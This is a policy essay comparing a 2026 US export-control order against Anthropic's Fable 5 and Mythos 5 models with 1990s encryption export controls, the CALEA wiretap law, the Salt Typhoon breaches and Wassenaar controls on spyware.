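Two weeks later, on 26 June, Lutnick sent a second letter. It exempted "certain trusted partners", their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign staff from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. Anthropic said the partners were American organisations that run and defend critical infrastructure. The letter did not ease the restrictions on Fable 5, the model that most customers used. The same day, another developer released its new models only to a small group of partners, at the government's request.

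Miller (2026) reports in *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* that the department withdrew the whole order on 30 June after reviewing the security concerns. Public access to Fable 5 returned that day.

This episode suggests that governments can control software when customers access it as a service. One letter made Fable 5 unavailable worldwide by the end of the evening because customers had never had a copy. PGP users did have copies, and prosecutors investigated the program for three years without getting any back.

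The speed harmed users abroad. Woodward and Rogoyski (2026) note in *Sovereign by necessity?* that businesses and government users in allied countries lost access without warning or contractual remedy. They advise these countries to negotiate guaranteed access and keep alternatives ready, including open-weight models, many of them now Chinese, which the US government cannot switch off.

### Why the government acted

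Lutnick's letter did not say what the threat was. David Sacks, who had been the White House's lead official on AI, gave the fullest public account of the government's reasons, which *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) sets out. Sacks said that a partner trusted by both the government and Anthropic had demonstrated a weakness in the model that made a cyber weapon operable. By his account, officials asked Anthropic to fix the weakness or withdraw the model, and Anthropic refused. The government then reluctantly used export controls, as a last resort, against a company that he said had "prioritized the continued offering of the consumer model over safety".

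Officials had reason to worry. In November 2025 Anthropic had disclosed that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used its coding agent to spy on about thirty organisations, with the AI doing an estimated 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work. Mayer Brown doubts much of the legal theory behind the June order, but accepts that officials had a factual basis for seeing a risk from foreign military intelligence services. There is also a case for using a private letter, because a public rule takes longer and might have revealed the weakness to attackers before anyone had fixed it.

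Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) disputes the seriousness of the finding. The company said the technique was narrow and had found only minor, already known flaws that other public models could also find. It argued that applying the same standard across the industry would stop new releases. Anthropic was losing business every day the order lasted, and Amazon, which reported the problem, also sells AI models. Rasser wrote in late July that it was still unclear whether any third party had checked Amazon's claims.

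Many people suspected a grudge. EFF pointed out that other companies' models had similar hacking abilities and faced only the voluntary framework. The Pentagon had already labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk. A district judge ruled that step illegal in August (Huamani, 2026, *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'*), but a divided appeals panel allowed it in a separate case (Law360, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the June order.

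According to Sacks, officials treated Anthropic differently because it had refused a request to act. The 26 June exemptions fit a security motive fairly well, since they restored access to Mythos 5 first for people who would use it for defence. The choice of a worldwide ban over a narrower measure is harder to explain.

### Is using a model remotely an export?

The letter cited two legal powers. One lets officials set interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. The other lets BIS demand a licence when an item might reach the military intelligence services of listed countries, including China and Russia. But Lutnick's order also applied to Canadians and Germans. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* says the department has often used "is informed" letters to stop chip sales to particular buyers, but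 calls the breadth of this one unprecedented.

Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, thinks the order had a plausible legal basis, depending on what the government was controlling. Weights fit export law best because they are the technology itself. But they stay on Anthropic's servers when a customer uses the model, so a control on weights would affect only the company's foreign employees, some of whom might be needed to fix the problem.

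Officials could instead say that they were controlling certain answers. Export rules define technology to include information necessary for developing or using a controlled item, so an answer that helped someone build a controlled hacking tool might qualify. That would justify blocking dangerous answers, but not all answers to foreigners unless Anthropic's filters did not work, which the two sides disputed.

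If any use of the model counts as an export, the government has much wider power but a much weaker legal position. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* calls this reading "a considerable stretch". The deemed-export rule covers only a "release" of technology, and BIS explained in 2016 that potential access is not a release because it does not reveal anything. Someone who sends Fable a question gets an answer but never sees the weights, design or source code.

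The government's best reply is that enough access to a model could transfer much of what makes it valuable through distillation, in which a developer sends the model huge numbers of questions and trains its own model on the answers. Anthropic has itself complained that Chinese developers do this. The essay responds by comparing distillation to reverse-engineering ordinary software. An engineer can sometimes work backwards from object code to source code, with great effort, yet under the export rules, giving a foreigner object code inside the United States is not a deemed export.

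That reading of the regulations is good, but it may understate the problem, since distillation appears to be a regular practice and not just a possibility. Even so, distillation is a better reason to limit mass querying than to ban a single question from a tourist.

The government's past practice also weakens its case. Mayer Brown cites three BIS advisory opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, which are still on the agency's website. Companies have relied on them for the view that remote use of software is not an export. Rozenshtein and Mayer Brown take the pending Remote Access Security Act as a sign that the agency lacked power over remote use. The bill is evidence of what the House believed, but it does not settle what the 2018 export statute means. BIS avoided the issue in its November rule on rented chips by tying the licences to the chips.

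Officials faced a similar problem with encryption in 1996 and handled it more openly. They added a special definition to the Commerce rules so that "export" included posting encryption software where foreigners could download it. The definition was broad, but companies could read it, and a foreigner who downloaded PGP did receive a copy of the software.

Legion LegalTech, an American company with employees in Canada, had built its product on Fable 5. It sued on 23 June and asked a federal judge in Washington to cancel the order (The Next Web, 2026). MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026) quotes the company's claim to a "contractual right and license" to use the model. Legion argued that no export statute gave the department the power to issue the order, and that the main emergency-powers statute exempts "informational materials". It also invoked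 the major questions doctrine, under which Congress must clearly authorize an agency to use a power of great economic importance. That doctrine had been central to the Supreme Court's decision in February against the administration's emergency tariffs.

Legion sued to have the order cancelled, and the department withdrew it a week later. Courts usually dismiss such a case unless the government is likely to do the same thing again. In the encryption cases, officials similarly changed the rules during Karn's appeal, after Bernstein's first victories and again before his rehearing, and each time the judges had to start over or stop. Whether or not this was planned, the government kept its broad reading of export law without having to defend it to the end of a case.

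### Free speech and licences for AI

EFF, which backed Bernstein's suit, argues that the June order raised the same free-speech problems as the encryption rules. It says that activists and ordinary users need the best tools to communicate, and that export controls are easy to abuse when officials impose them without clear standards. It accepts that real hacking risks may justify limited rules.

Model weights are only partly comparable to source code. Bernstein and Junger wanted to publish code for other people to read. Anthropic keeps its weights secret, and nobody would read them for their ideas even if it published them. That makes them more like object code, on which the Ninth Circuit panel took no position. The model's answers are a better candidate for First Amendment protection, since people read them and use them to write.

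The panel's complaints about licensing apply more easily to AI models. The panel relied on *Freedman v. Maryland*, a 1965 film censorship case in which the Supreme Court required censors to decide within a short fixed time and carry the burden of proof, and required that prompt court review be available. Lutnick's letter set no deadline and no standard that Anthropic could meet to get its models back. The 2018 export statute also exempts the department's decisions from the usual court review.

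Rasser's proposal for a new AI security agency would supply most of what was missing. In an emergency, the agency would have 72 hours to check a claim and could then issue a temporary order. The order would lapse unless the agency gave written findings within 30 days, and courts could review the result. The burden of proof would stay with the government. The new agency would also borrow staff from the NSA, so NSA experts would again review commercial products. Anthropic says the government should be able to block unsafe releases under a statute with a fair and transparent process.

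*Bernstein* bears more directly on the NSA's December 2026 plans for AI research on cryptography. If the agency could demand to see code-breaking results before publication and hold them back, it would be licensing scientific papers, which is close to what the panel condemned. But the panel also noted an exception for publications that would "surely result in direct, immediate, and irreparable damage" to the country. The government never claimed that Snuffle would do that, but it could make the claim much more convincingly about a working method for breaking the encryption that protects banks.

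## Why the United States gave up most encryption controls

By January 2000 the government had dropped most of its encryption controls, although no court ruling or act of Congress had forced it to. Participants and historians still disagree about why, and the reason affects what we can learn from the episode about AI. If the controls failed because foreigners could get the same products elsewhere, they are a poor guide to a technology that foreigners cannot easily copy. But if a rich industry defeated them by lobbying, the AI industry could do the same.

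### The 1996 report

Congress used a 1994 defence bill to order an independent study of encryption policy. The National Research Council published the study, *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society*, on 30 May 1996. Thirteen of the sixteen committee members had security clearances, and they concluded that the public could debate the policy sensibly without access to classified information. That made it harder for officials to answer critics by appealing to secret evidence.

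The committee thought that widespread private encryption was inevitable and that the government should manage the change. Its main proposals were:

- No law should ban any form of encryption inside the United States.
- Officials should relax export controls step by step but keep some of them.
- Companies should be able to export 56-bit DES easily, and officials should raise the limit as computers improve.
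- Approved companies should be able to use stronger products abroad if they agree to hand over decrypted information on a lawful request.
- The State Department should approve applications unless it has a good reason to refuse, perhaps within 14 days of the NSA's approval.

Keeping some controls would "buy time" for the security agencies to adjust. Exporters would still have to show the government how their products worked. Washington Technology's *NRC Recommendations Could Enhance Security* (1996) adds that the NRC panel wanted more research money and penalties for criminals who used encryption.

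The committee also had a security argument for relaxing the controls. If foreign companies took over the market, American officials would know less about the products, and foreign governments could press their own companies to sell Americans weak encryption.

The committee expected 56-bit DES to be good enough for most purposes for another decade, reasoning that only well-funded and highly motivated organisations could break it, but EFF's small team broke it two years later.

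### From 56 bits to no limit

In October 1996 Vice President Al Gore announced that the government would allow exports of 56-bit encryption in return for key recovery, although the committee had advised against promoting key recovery aggressively. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Encryption Technology* (January 2001), officials granted licences for six months at a time and renewed them only if the company was making progress on key recovery.

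In November President Clinton moved control of commercial encryption exports from the State Department to the Commerce Department. Industry had wanted this, but the transfer also gave the Justice Department, which includes the FBI, an advisory role in licensing. Commerce officials normally had to consider whether comparable products were available abroad, but Clinton's order exempted encryption from that requirement on the grounds that exporting it could harm national security even if they were.

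By March 1998 the policy was in trouble. Commerce Secretary William Daley called it the right policy but said its implementation had failed. That September, two months after EFF's demonstration, the administration stopped asking for key recovery in 56-bit products. Rules issued in December also eased sales to American subsidiaries and to the finance, insurance, health care and online commerce industries. A year later the administration dropped the limit on key length.

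| Date of rules | Longest key in most exports without key recovery |
|---|---|
| Before December 1996 | 40 bits |
| December 1996 | 56 bits, if the company promised to develop key recovery within two years |
| December 1998 | 56 bits, with no promise |
| January 2000 | Any length, for non-government buyers outside seven countries |

### The SAFE Act

Representative Bob Goodlatte, a Virginia Republican, wrote the Security and Freedom through Encryption (SAFE) Act to loosen the export rules. Five House committees considered it in 1997. The National Security and Intelligence committees reversed parts of it to keep or tighten the controls. The Intelligence Committee also adopted an amendment close to FBI director Louis Freeh's proposal that manufacturers build key recovery into their products. The amended bill could therefore have created domestic encryption controls, which the United States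 had never had. The Rules Committee, which decides what reaches the House floor, took no action on the bill.

Senators were just as divided. A 1997 bill by John McCain, an Arizona Republican, stayed close to the administration's policy, but Freeh still had reservations because Americans could use strong encryption without key recovery. Conrad Burns, a Montana Republican, proposed replacing licences with a report to the Commerce Department within 30 days after an export. He also chaired the subcommittee that planned to take up the National Research Council's findings in June 1996, as Tech Monitor reported.

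By April 1999 McCain had joined Burns and two Democrats in backing a bill to raise the export limit to 64 bits immediately and allow 128-bit exports by 2002. Goodlatte had reintroduced the SAFE Act that February, and 257 of the 435 House members co-sponsored it, including most leaders of both parties.

The same five committees again produced conflicting versions. The Judiciary, Commerce and International Relations versions would all have loosened export controls and barred the government from requiring key escrow. But the Commerce version would also have made it a crime to disobey a court order to decrypt information, which alarmed privacy groups. The International Relations version called for officials to consult the FBI and the Drug Enforcement Administration before licensing exports to major drug-producing countries. The Armed Services and Intelligence versions would have increased the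 President's power to restrict exports. All five went to the Rules Committee on 23 July 1999 and went no further.

The administration announced its retreat in September 1999. The prospect of Congress passing the SAFE Act explains that decision more plausibly than it explains the end of Clipper, which had failed years before the bill gained its 257 co-sponsors. Pednekar-Magal and Shields, whose 2003 study Jarvis and Martin discuss, argued that the White House dropped Clipper because it knew Congress would otherwise kill it with the act. Even in 1999, the co-sponsors were 33 short of the two-thirds majority needed to override a veto if every member voted, and they would first have had to agree on one version of the bill. Acting before Congress also let the administration keep the rules as regulations, which a later president could change.

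### The coalition for looser rules

Microsoft led the industry's campaign. Jarvis and Martin describe a day-long meeting where Bill Gates and Jim Bidzos, the head of RSA Data Security, planned how to overturn the rules. Gates later directed Bidzos to lobbyists with good access to Clinton's inner circle. Stewart Baker, the NSA's former general counsel, says that Microsoft did most of its lobbying through trade associations it dominated and that it supported civil liberties groups. The industry-funded Center for Democracy and Technology coordinated the cryptographers' 1997 paper on the risks of key recovery. That funding helps explain how the paper's technical argument reached Washington, but it is no reason to doubt the argument, which anyone could check.

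In March 1998 more than 100 companies and organisations formed Americans for Computer Privacy to lobby against export controls and compulsory key recovery. Its members included Microsoft, America Online and the National Rifle Association.

Free-market Republicans saw the controls as government interference with a growing industry. Burns said that electronic commerce would not reach its potential "until we get the federal government out of the way". *Confronting a Crisis*, an article in the libertarian magazine *Reason*, criticized officials for using Cold War rules to equate encryption exports with arms sales. Jim Dempsey, who worked at the Center for Democracy and Technology, recalls that some of the industry's strongest supporters in Congress came from rural areas. They thought the internet would give their constituents information that distance had kept from them.

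These groups could support the same bill without agreeing on much else. In July 1998 several software companies offered a compromise called "private doorbell", which would capture data for the police before a product encrypted it. Privacy groups were unlikely to see that as a victory, but they needed the companies. "Silicon Valley plus the privacy community usually wins," Baker says, and he considers privacy groups far less formidable on their own.

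### Could foreigners buy it elsewhere?

Opponents of the controls published counts of foreign encryption products throughout the 1990s. The Software Publishers Association, an industry group, found 143 in June 1993. Trusted Information Systems, a computer security company, found 656 from 29 countries in 1997. Researchers at George Washington University found more than 800 from 35 countries in June 1999 and judged at least 167 of them strong.

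The product counts show that foreign companies could make encryption, but they don't measure how many people used it. According to the National Research Council, Trusted Information Systems had brochures for every product in its survey but had obtained fewer than a tenth of the products. Government officials accepted that strong foreign products existed but replied that few people used them.

Sales figures would have been much better evidence. Clinton's 1996 order also told officials not to consider whether foreigners sold a close equivalent when deciding which American products to release from export controls. If foreign availability had driven the policy, we would expect officials to have released products with close foreign equivalents first.

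The prediction that foreign companies would supply strong encryption probably mattered more. A presidential advisory panel reported in 1998 that American software companies were forming partnerships with foreign encryption suppliers, who could add strong encryption to American programs. The panel thought German, Swiss, Canadian, Russian and Israeli companies had all benefited from the American rules. That March, Network Associates, which had bought Philip Zimmermann's company, arranged for a Swiss company to write its own version of PGP from a published book. A Dutch firm sold the result under the PGP name. William Reinsch, who ran export licensing at the Commerce Department, later said that if foreigners were going to buy encryption, it was better for them to buy American products than foreign ones that officials knew nothing about.

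### The cost in lost sales

The industry's estimates of what the controls cost varied enormously.

| Organisation | Estimate |
|---|---|
| Software Publishers Association, citing a security industry survey | $160 million in known losses in 1993 |
| Business Software Alliance, 1993 | $6–9 billion of American companies' revenue at risk |
| Computer Systems Policy Project, 1995 | In 2000, $3–6 billion in encryption products and $30–60 billion in associated computer systems |
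| Economic Strategy Institute, 1998 | $35–96 billion in losses to the American economy by 2002 |

The first three organisations were trade groups whose members wanted to export. The Economic Strategy Institute was a think tank, and the Congressional Research Service reports the institute's figures without naming a funder. The institute's total included slower growth and lost savings throughout the economy as well as lost sales.

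The National Research Council could not estimate the size of the affected market to within a factor of 100. Foreign customers who rejected an American bid seldom said whether they objected to the weak encryption or the price. If a company refused to buy a word processor because its encryption was weak, it was also unclear how much of the lost sale to count, since encryption was a minor feature. The Council still thought that the lowest estimates, a few hundred million dollars a year, were significant and likely to grow.

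Industry's argument that it would lose foreign markets worked despite poor figures. Jarvis and Martin interviewed eleven people involved in the dispute and concluded that this fear was the main reason key escrow ended. Bruce McConnell, who co-chaired Clinton's inter-agency committee on encryption, called industry "the strongest voice and the biggest factor". Dorothy Denning largely agreed, but Richard George, a former NSA technical director, did not see industry as a big influence.

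Baker doubts that the commercial argument was sound. He suggests that a company could have sold escrowed products in Turkey and left the keys there, under the control of Turkish courts. But he says that "nobody looked too closely" and that nobody relied on the NSA for market research.

Eleven people's recollections of events more than twenty years earlier are limited evidence, and Jarvis and Martin date the end of key escrow to about 1997, before most of the export limits were lifted. But the order of the later concessions supports those recollections. If officials were mainly worried about lost sales, we would expect them to have helped the most valuable commercial customers first, whether or not a foreign company sold the same thing. The 1998 rules did help finance, insurance, health care and online commerce first, and the 2000 rules then freed mass-market products. Lost sales, or at least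 the fear of them, are the best-supported explanation.

### The courts

The timing suggests that the courts mattered. A Ninth Circuit panel ruled for Daniel Bernstein in May 1999, and the administration announced its new policy four months later. George called the court rulings the "main driver" of the end of key escrow, although he also stressed wider public anger about privacy.

McConnell, however, says that the policy papers sent to senior officials and the President never described the cases as material to key escrow. But he stopped being co-chair in 1997, so his account does not cover the government's reaction to the 1999 ruling. Justice Department memos from the summer of 1999 would be much better evidence.

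Fear of losing in court probably does not fully explain why the government loosened the rules. Bernstein's victory covered source code, not the object code that companies sold. Officials worried only about the courts could have freed published source code and kept the limits on commercial products, but they freed both. An earlier draft lacked the exemption for freely available source code, which appeared in the final rules of January 2000 after industry and privacy groups complained. Fear of another defeat may well have influenced that exemption, but it does not explain why Microsoft could export a stronger browser.

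### Allied governments

Key recovery could work internationally only if other governments joined in. A German company was unlikely to buy a product if the US government could get the keys and the German government could not, and criminals could buy encryption products from any country that stayed out.

American officials took the idea to the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of 29 mostly rich countries. France supported it, as did Britain until Labour came to power in 1997. Australia, Canada, Denmark and Finland opposed it. The OECD's 1997 guidelines said that national policies "may allow" lawful access to keys or decrypted messages, which neither endorsed nor rejected the American plan. The European Commission was more openly critical that October.

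Allied refusal seriously weakened key recovery. It also made the industry's argument more convincing, because companies could now point to governments that did not want the products. This makes the two explanations hard to separate. If an allied government had adopted key recovery and its citizens had still refused American products, that would have shown that customers were the real obstacle, but too few governments tried it. Allied refusal is a weaker explanation for the end of the export limits, since the United States could have kept those without any foreign key-recovery system.

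### Election politics

Gore had promoted Clipper and announced the 1996 offer. When he announced in September 1999 that the government would give up most encryption controls, he was running for president, and the technology industry was a valuable source of money and support.

The direct evidence is thin. Bidzos says he raised the issue with Clinton at a Democratic fundraising event in California in late 1997. By his account, Clinton replied, "I think you have the better argument," but said that the heads of the CIA, NSA and FBI were all urging caution. The administration kept its limits for nearly two more years, so the conversation was not enough to end them.

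Campaign memos linking the 1999 decision to donors or voters would strengthen this explanation. The timing alone doesn't strengthen it, because Congress was also pushing hardest against the controls that year. Most leaders of both parties supported the SAFE Act, so Gore had little to gain from defending the controls, whatever he thought of them.

### The NSA's other methods

The NSA may have stopped defending the limits because it expected to get the information in other ways. Documents that Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor, leaked in 2013 described BULLRUN, a programme to defeat commercial encryption by breaking it, influencing technical standards and inserting weaknesses into products. According to a 2010 British intelligence document, the NSA had led an aggressive effort of this kind "for the past decade", which puts its start at about the time the export limits ended.

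In one case, the NSA allegedly promoted a standard random number generator that contained a hidden flaw. Encryption programs use random numbers to make keys, so anyone who can predict the numbers can work out the keys. RSA, the company that had fought the export rules, made this generator the default in one of its products.

Meredith Whittaker (2024), in *AI, Encryption, and the Sins of the 90s*, suggests that the agencies gave way on encryption because technology companies were collecting so much data that officials could ask for it instead. Whittaker is president of Signal, which makes an encrypted messaging app, and she admits that she has "no hard proof". Jarvis and Martin suggest instead that the NSA first lost the public argument and then spent more on covert methods. Foley also says the agency abandoned public lobbying for "shadier technology". An NSA plan or budget from before September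 1999 could show which account is right.

That same month, Clinton sent Congress a bill to help the government work around encryption. It would provide $80 million over four years for an FBI technical centre and let the government keep its decryption methods secret in court. The NSA had also opposed any law that did not make companies tell the government what they exported and to whom, and the new rules still required them to report much of that information. The agency's interests therefore help explain which controls survived, but not why the limits on key length ended.

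### What stayed in force after 2000

The rules of 14 January 2000 kept several controls:

- Exporters needed a technical review of a product before selling it abroad without a licence.
- Sales to foreign governments still required a licence. In July the administration relaxed this for members of the European Union and eight other countries.
- Cuba, Iran, Iraq, Libya, North Korea, Sudan and Syria remained off limits.
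- Companies had to report where their products went.

Officials gave the easiest treatment to "retail" products, which they identified by function, sales volume and method of distribution. Industry was satisfied, but the American Civil Liberties Union, EFF and EPIC complained that the remaining rules were ambiguous and too burdensome for individuals. They also wanted Congress to write the changes into law, because another administration could reverse them. Congress had not done so by January 2001. The licensing system survived, and the Commerce Department used a later version of it against Anthropic's models in June 2026.

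### Was it a victory for privacy?

Kehl and colleagues describe this as a victory for a broad coalition whose predictions came true. Strong encryption made online banking, electronic medical records and much other internet business possible. Foley is less sure the dispute was settled, since the FBI soon resumed its demands. She quotes Peter Denning, a computer scientist married to Dorothy Denning, who said of the case against encryption, "we never found a good solution to it."

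Whittaker objects that the coalition lost on privacy even though it won on encryption. In 1997, during the dispute, the Clinton administration published a plan for internet commerce that endorsed advertising as a source of revenue and put no limits on the data companies could collect. Companies quickly encrypted credit card payments because they needed that encryption to do business. The large email providers did not make PGP-style encryption a standard feature, so they could still read their customers' messages, and the government could ask for them.

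She gives the example of Jessica Burgess, a Nebraska mother who went to prison after helping her daughter get an abortion. Meta, which owns Facebook, gave the police unencrypted messages that became key evidence. For more than twenty years, the law had allowed Meta to encrypt such messages but had not required it to.

Whittaker accepts that 1999 was a win "in a narrow sense" and that a world of government-approved backdoors would have been worse. She criticizes advocates who treated the government as the only threat to privacy and trusted companies to do the rest. Keeping the export limits would not have stopped companies from collecting data, so liberalization did not cause the loss she describes. It also allowed companies to encrypt phones and far more web traffic after Snowden's disclosures. Preventing the loss would have required a privacy law that restricted companies. Baker's view that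 privacy groups were weak without industry suggests that they would have struggled to pass one over industry's opposition.

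## What advocates gained and lost by working with security agencies on wiretapping and spyware

Privacy groups fought the encryption controls from outside, with money from the software industry. In two other disputes, people who wanted to prevent harm worked through security policy. In 1994, EFF's Washington staff helped write a wiretap law that the FBI wanted. In 2013, human-rights groups won export controls on spyware through the Wassenaar Arrangement, an agreement among governments on trade in arms and sensitive technology.

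### What the FBI wanted from telephone companies

Agents once tapped a telephone by attaching equipment to its wires. Digital switches, mobile phones and features such as call forwarding made that harder. A court could already order a company to help with a wiretap, but no law required the company to design its network to make wiretaps possible. Starting in 1992, the FBI asked Congress to impose that requirement on every kind of communications network.

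The government also hoped the law would help it deal with encryption. In the Congressional Record's *Administration's Digital Telephony Proposal* (1992), a senator warned that officials wanted "trap doors" in any encryption suspects might use. According to MIT OpenCourseWare (2005), declassified documents show plans from 1991 onwards to use the telephone bill as a "beachhead we can exploit for the encryption fix".

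EFF coordinated a coalition of more than 50 companies and associations that blocked the FBI's bills for two years. In 1994 Senator Patrick Leahy and Representative Don Edwards, Democrats who had helped stop the earlier bills, concluded that some version would pass that year. They drafted a narrower one and asked EFF to help.

### What EFF negotiated

Congress passed the Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act (CALEA) on 7 October 1994. It requires telephone companies to be able to isolate a suspect's calls and deliver them to investigators who have legal authority. In a statement the next day, EFF (1994) listed the limits it had helped to obtain:

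- The duty did not apply to internet providers, email systems or other online services.
- A telephone company did not have to decrypt a customer's messages unless it held the key.
- Police needed a court order, based on "specific and articulable facts", to get records such as a list of the people someone had emailed. Previously they needed only a subpoena, which they could get without a judge.
- Police using a pen register, which records the numbers a telephone dials, could not use it to get the telephone's location as well.
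- An employee of the telephone company had to start each wiretap, so police could not do it remotely.
- Industry groups would write the technical standards, and anyone could ask the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) to change a standard that endangered privacy or network security.

Jerry Berman, EFF's policy director, still doubted that the law was necessary. At a House hearing in September, he and two telephone industry witnesses had said that the FBI had not proved its case, though all three considered this bill much better than the earlier ones. He defended EFF's involvement by arguing that a law was coming anyway and that EFF had kept the internet out of it: "We have carved cyberspace out of this legislation."

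The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) and EPIC opposed CALEA, and many of EFF's own members felt betrayed. Berman left within months and founded the Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT) with other Washington staff. CALEA was the best-known cause of the split, though EFF also had disputes over money and management. EFF moved to San Francisco and put more effort into lawsuits, including Daniel Bernstein's. The split may have done less damage than it seemed at the time. In the encryption dispute, CDT worked with companies and Congress while EFF went to court and built a code-breaking machine, and one organisation might have struggled to do both.

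### How well the limits lasted

Despite the exemption for online services, the law let the FCC extend the wiretap duty to any service that replaced a substantial part of local telephone service, if it found this to be in the public interest. In 2004 the Justice Department, the FBI and the Drug Enforcement Administration asked it to do so. The next year the FCC extended the duty to broadband providers and to internet calling services that connect to the telephone network. EFF and CDT, now on the same side, challenged the decision in court with universities and companies, and lost by two votes to one in 2006.

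| What EFF's negotiators won | What happened later |
|---|---|
| Online services exempt from the wiretap duty | The FCC included broadband and some internet calling in 2005; email and messaging services remain exempt |
| No duty to decrypt without the key | Still law |
| Court orders for online records | Still law, but police also used these orders to get telephone location histories until the Supreme Court generally required a warrant in 2018 |
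| Yearly public reports on spending | The FBI failed to produce the report due in 1995 |
| Wiretap systems that do not endanger the network | The FCC ruled in January 2025 that CALEA requires companies to secure their networks, and withdrew the ruling that November |

The decryption clause was probably the most valuable of these. It is one reason an American company can offer encrypted messages that it cannot read. FBI director Louis Freeh made clear in 1994 that he would return to Congress if encryption obstructed wiretaps, and he did, without success.

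The limits that a company or a judge could apply without help from the FCC or the FBI lasted best. For example, a telephone company can refuse to decrypt a call by citing the statute. Limits that relied on an agency to act did worse. EPIC (1995) called the missing spending report a clear violation of the law. In the Congressional Record's *FBI Report on Wiretap Capacity 2/96* (1996), a senator insisted that the public process "is working" but conceded that the FBI had released its capacity figures only after the deadline for public comment.

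In 1997 the ACLU, EPIC and EFF asked officials to delay CALEA until industry had settled its security procedures. EPIC's *Lawfare* (2024) quotes a later assessment that "that didn't happen" and that work on the wiretap requirements went ahead. Telephone companies were slow to comply for other reasons, and the FCC moved their deadline from October 1998 to June 2002, according to the Congressional Research Service (2007).

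### What Salt Typhoon did with the wiretap systems

In 2024 investigators discovered that Chinese state-backed hackers, known as Salt Typhoon, had broken into American telephone and internet companies. *US Was Warned of Telecoms Risk Years Before Salt Typhoon Hack* (Gallagher, 2026) reports that the hackers breached at least nine major American providers. *FCC rolls back telecom cybersecurity rules* (Axios, 2025) gives a later official estimate of at least 600 affected organisations in more than 80 countries.

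Many critics of CALEA took this as proof they had been right. EFF wrote that the hackers had "apparently" compromised the path companies built for police access, and that the path likely existed because of laws like CALEA. The public evidence supports part of this. The FBI and CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, said in a joint statement that the hackers had copied some information connected with court-ordered requests. China could use such information to learn which of its agents the FBI was watching. The hackers also stole customers' call records and got into the private communications of a small number of people, mostly in government or politics.

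But the hackers probably did not get in mainly through the wiretap systems. Nextgov/FCW's *Chinese telecom espionage began with ‘much broader’ aims, officials say* (2024) quotes a senior FBI official as saying that the hackers had reached these systems but had not necessarily entered through them. At two companies, the evidence indicated that they had explored other parts of the network first. The Record reports that officials corrected earlier stories describing the wiretap systems as the hackers' focus. The official statements also do not say that the hackers used the wiretap equipment to listen to calls.

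American networks had many other weaknesses. A 2022 report for CISA, which the agency kept from the public for four years, warned that attackers could easily compromise them from anywhere in the world. Telephone companies also keep call records for their own purposes, so Salt Typhoon would have had much to steal even without CALEA. The law added a standard place inside each network where an intruder could look for the government's targets. Without it, companies would still have received wiretap orders, but their systems would have varied more, and some would have needed an employee to connect each tap by hand. Matt Blaze, who found the flaw in Clipper, told a House committee in April 2025 that this human involvement had disappeared and that "something like Salt Typhoon was inevitable" (The Washington Times, 2025).

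An older case in Greece is better evidence that intruders can use a built-in wiretap function against the people it is supposed to protect. In 2004 and 2005, someone secretly activated the interception software in Vodafone's Greek network and tapped about 100 mobile phones, including the prime minister's. Such software existed to meet European governments' interception requirements as well as American law.

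In February 2026 the FBI found an intrusion into one of its own systems, which stored pen-register data. Nextgov/FCW's *Suspected Chinese breach of FBI system exposed surveillance targets’ phone numbers* (2026) could not confirm reports of a link to China. The breach suggests that lists of surveillance targets attract spies wherever officials keep them, but it is weak evidence about CALEA because the system belonged to the FBI.

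The FCC issued its January 2025 ruling in response to Salt Typhoon. Brendan Carr, who became chairman that month, opposed the ruling as "neither lawful nor effective" and said that CALEA was the wrong law for the purpose. After the FCC reversed the ruling in November, a dissenting commissioner said it had been the agency's only meaningful response to the attack. The FCC (2025) said that companies had since shown stronger security after months of talks. The agency responsible for enforcing CALEA had decided that the law imposed no general duty to secure networks, 31 years after EFF told its supporters that it protected network security.

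### Would the FBI have got a worse law?

Berman's defence depends on whether Leahy and Edwards were right that a bill would pass. The FBI had failed for two years to get one passed, so another delay was possible. But Congress was now offering telephone companies $500 million towards their costs, which weakened the coalition. Edwards retired in January 1995, and the Oklahoma City bombing that April made Congress keener to help the FBI. However, when Congress passed an antiterrorism law in 1996, it left out several wider wiretap powers that President Clinton wanted, so a harsher CALEA was not certain either.

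Congress would most likely have passed a similar law in 1994 without EFF. Leahy and Edwards already wanted a narrow bill, and both chambers approved it by voice vote although the ACLU and EPIC opposed it. EFF was therefore responsible for only some of the bill's limits. It pushed specifically for requiring court orders for online records, which the bill might not have included otherwise. In return, EFF, a well-known civil liberties group, supported a wiretap law and lost much of its Washington staff.

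### Spyware and the Wassenaar Arrangement

After the Arab Spring of 2011, reporters and researchers found that Western companies had sold surveillance tools to governments accused of torture and other abuses. Lawfare names Gamma International, Amesys and Hacking Team among the suppliers. Human-rights groups asked governments for a new control to block such sales, and export licensing was an obvious choice. Britain had already told Gamma in 2012 that it needed an export licence for its FinSpy spyware because the program contained encryption.

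The Wassenaar Arrangement has 42 member governments, including the United States, Russia and almost all of the European Union. They agree by consensus on lists of items to control, but each government writes its own rules and decides which licences to grant. In December 2013 they added to the lists equipment for monitoring internet traffic across a network and tools for "intrusion software", which gets into a computer or telephone.

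Britain proposed the intrusion controls and described their target as "offensive cyber tools", a phrase quoted by Omanovic (2013) in *International agreement reached controlling export of mass and intrusive surveillance technology*. That is a concern about hacking in general, whereas the campaigners were worried about police forces spying on dissidents. Omanovic's organisation, Privacy International, still welcomed the agreement as the first recognition that tools used by intelligence agencies and police needed export controls.

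### How the wording caught security researchers

The members defined intrusion software as software designed to avoid detection or defeat a device's protections so that it can take or change data or alter how a program runs. They controlled exports of the systems that create, deliver or command this software, and of the technology for developing it. They did not control the software itself, so nobody needed a licence to carry an infected laptop abroad.

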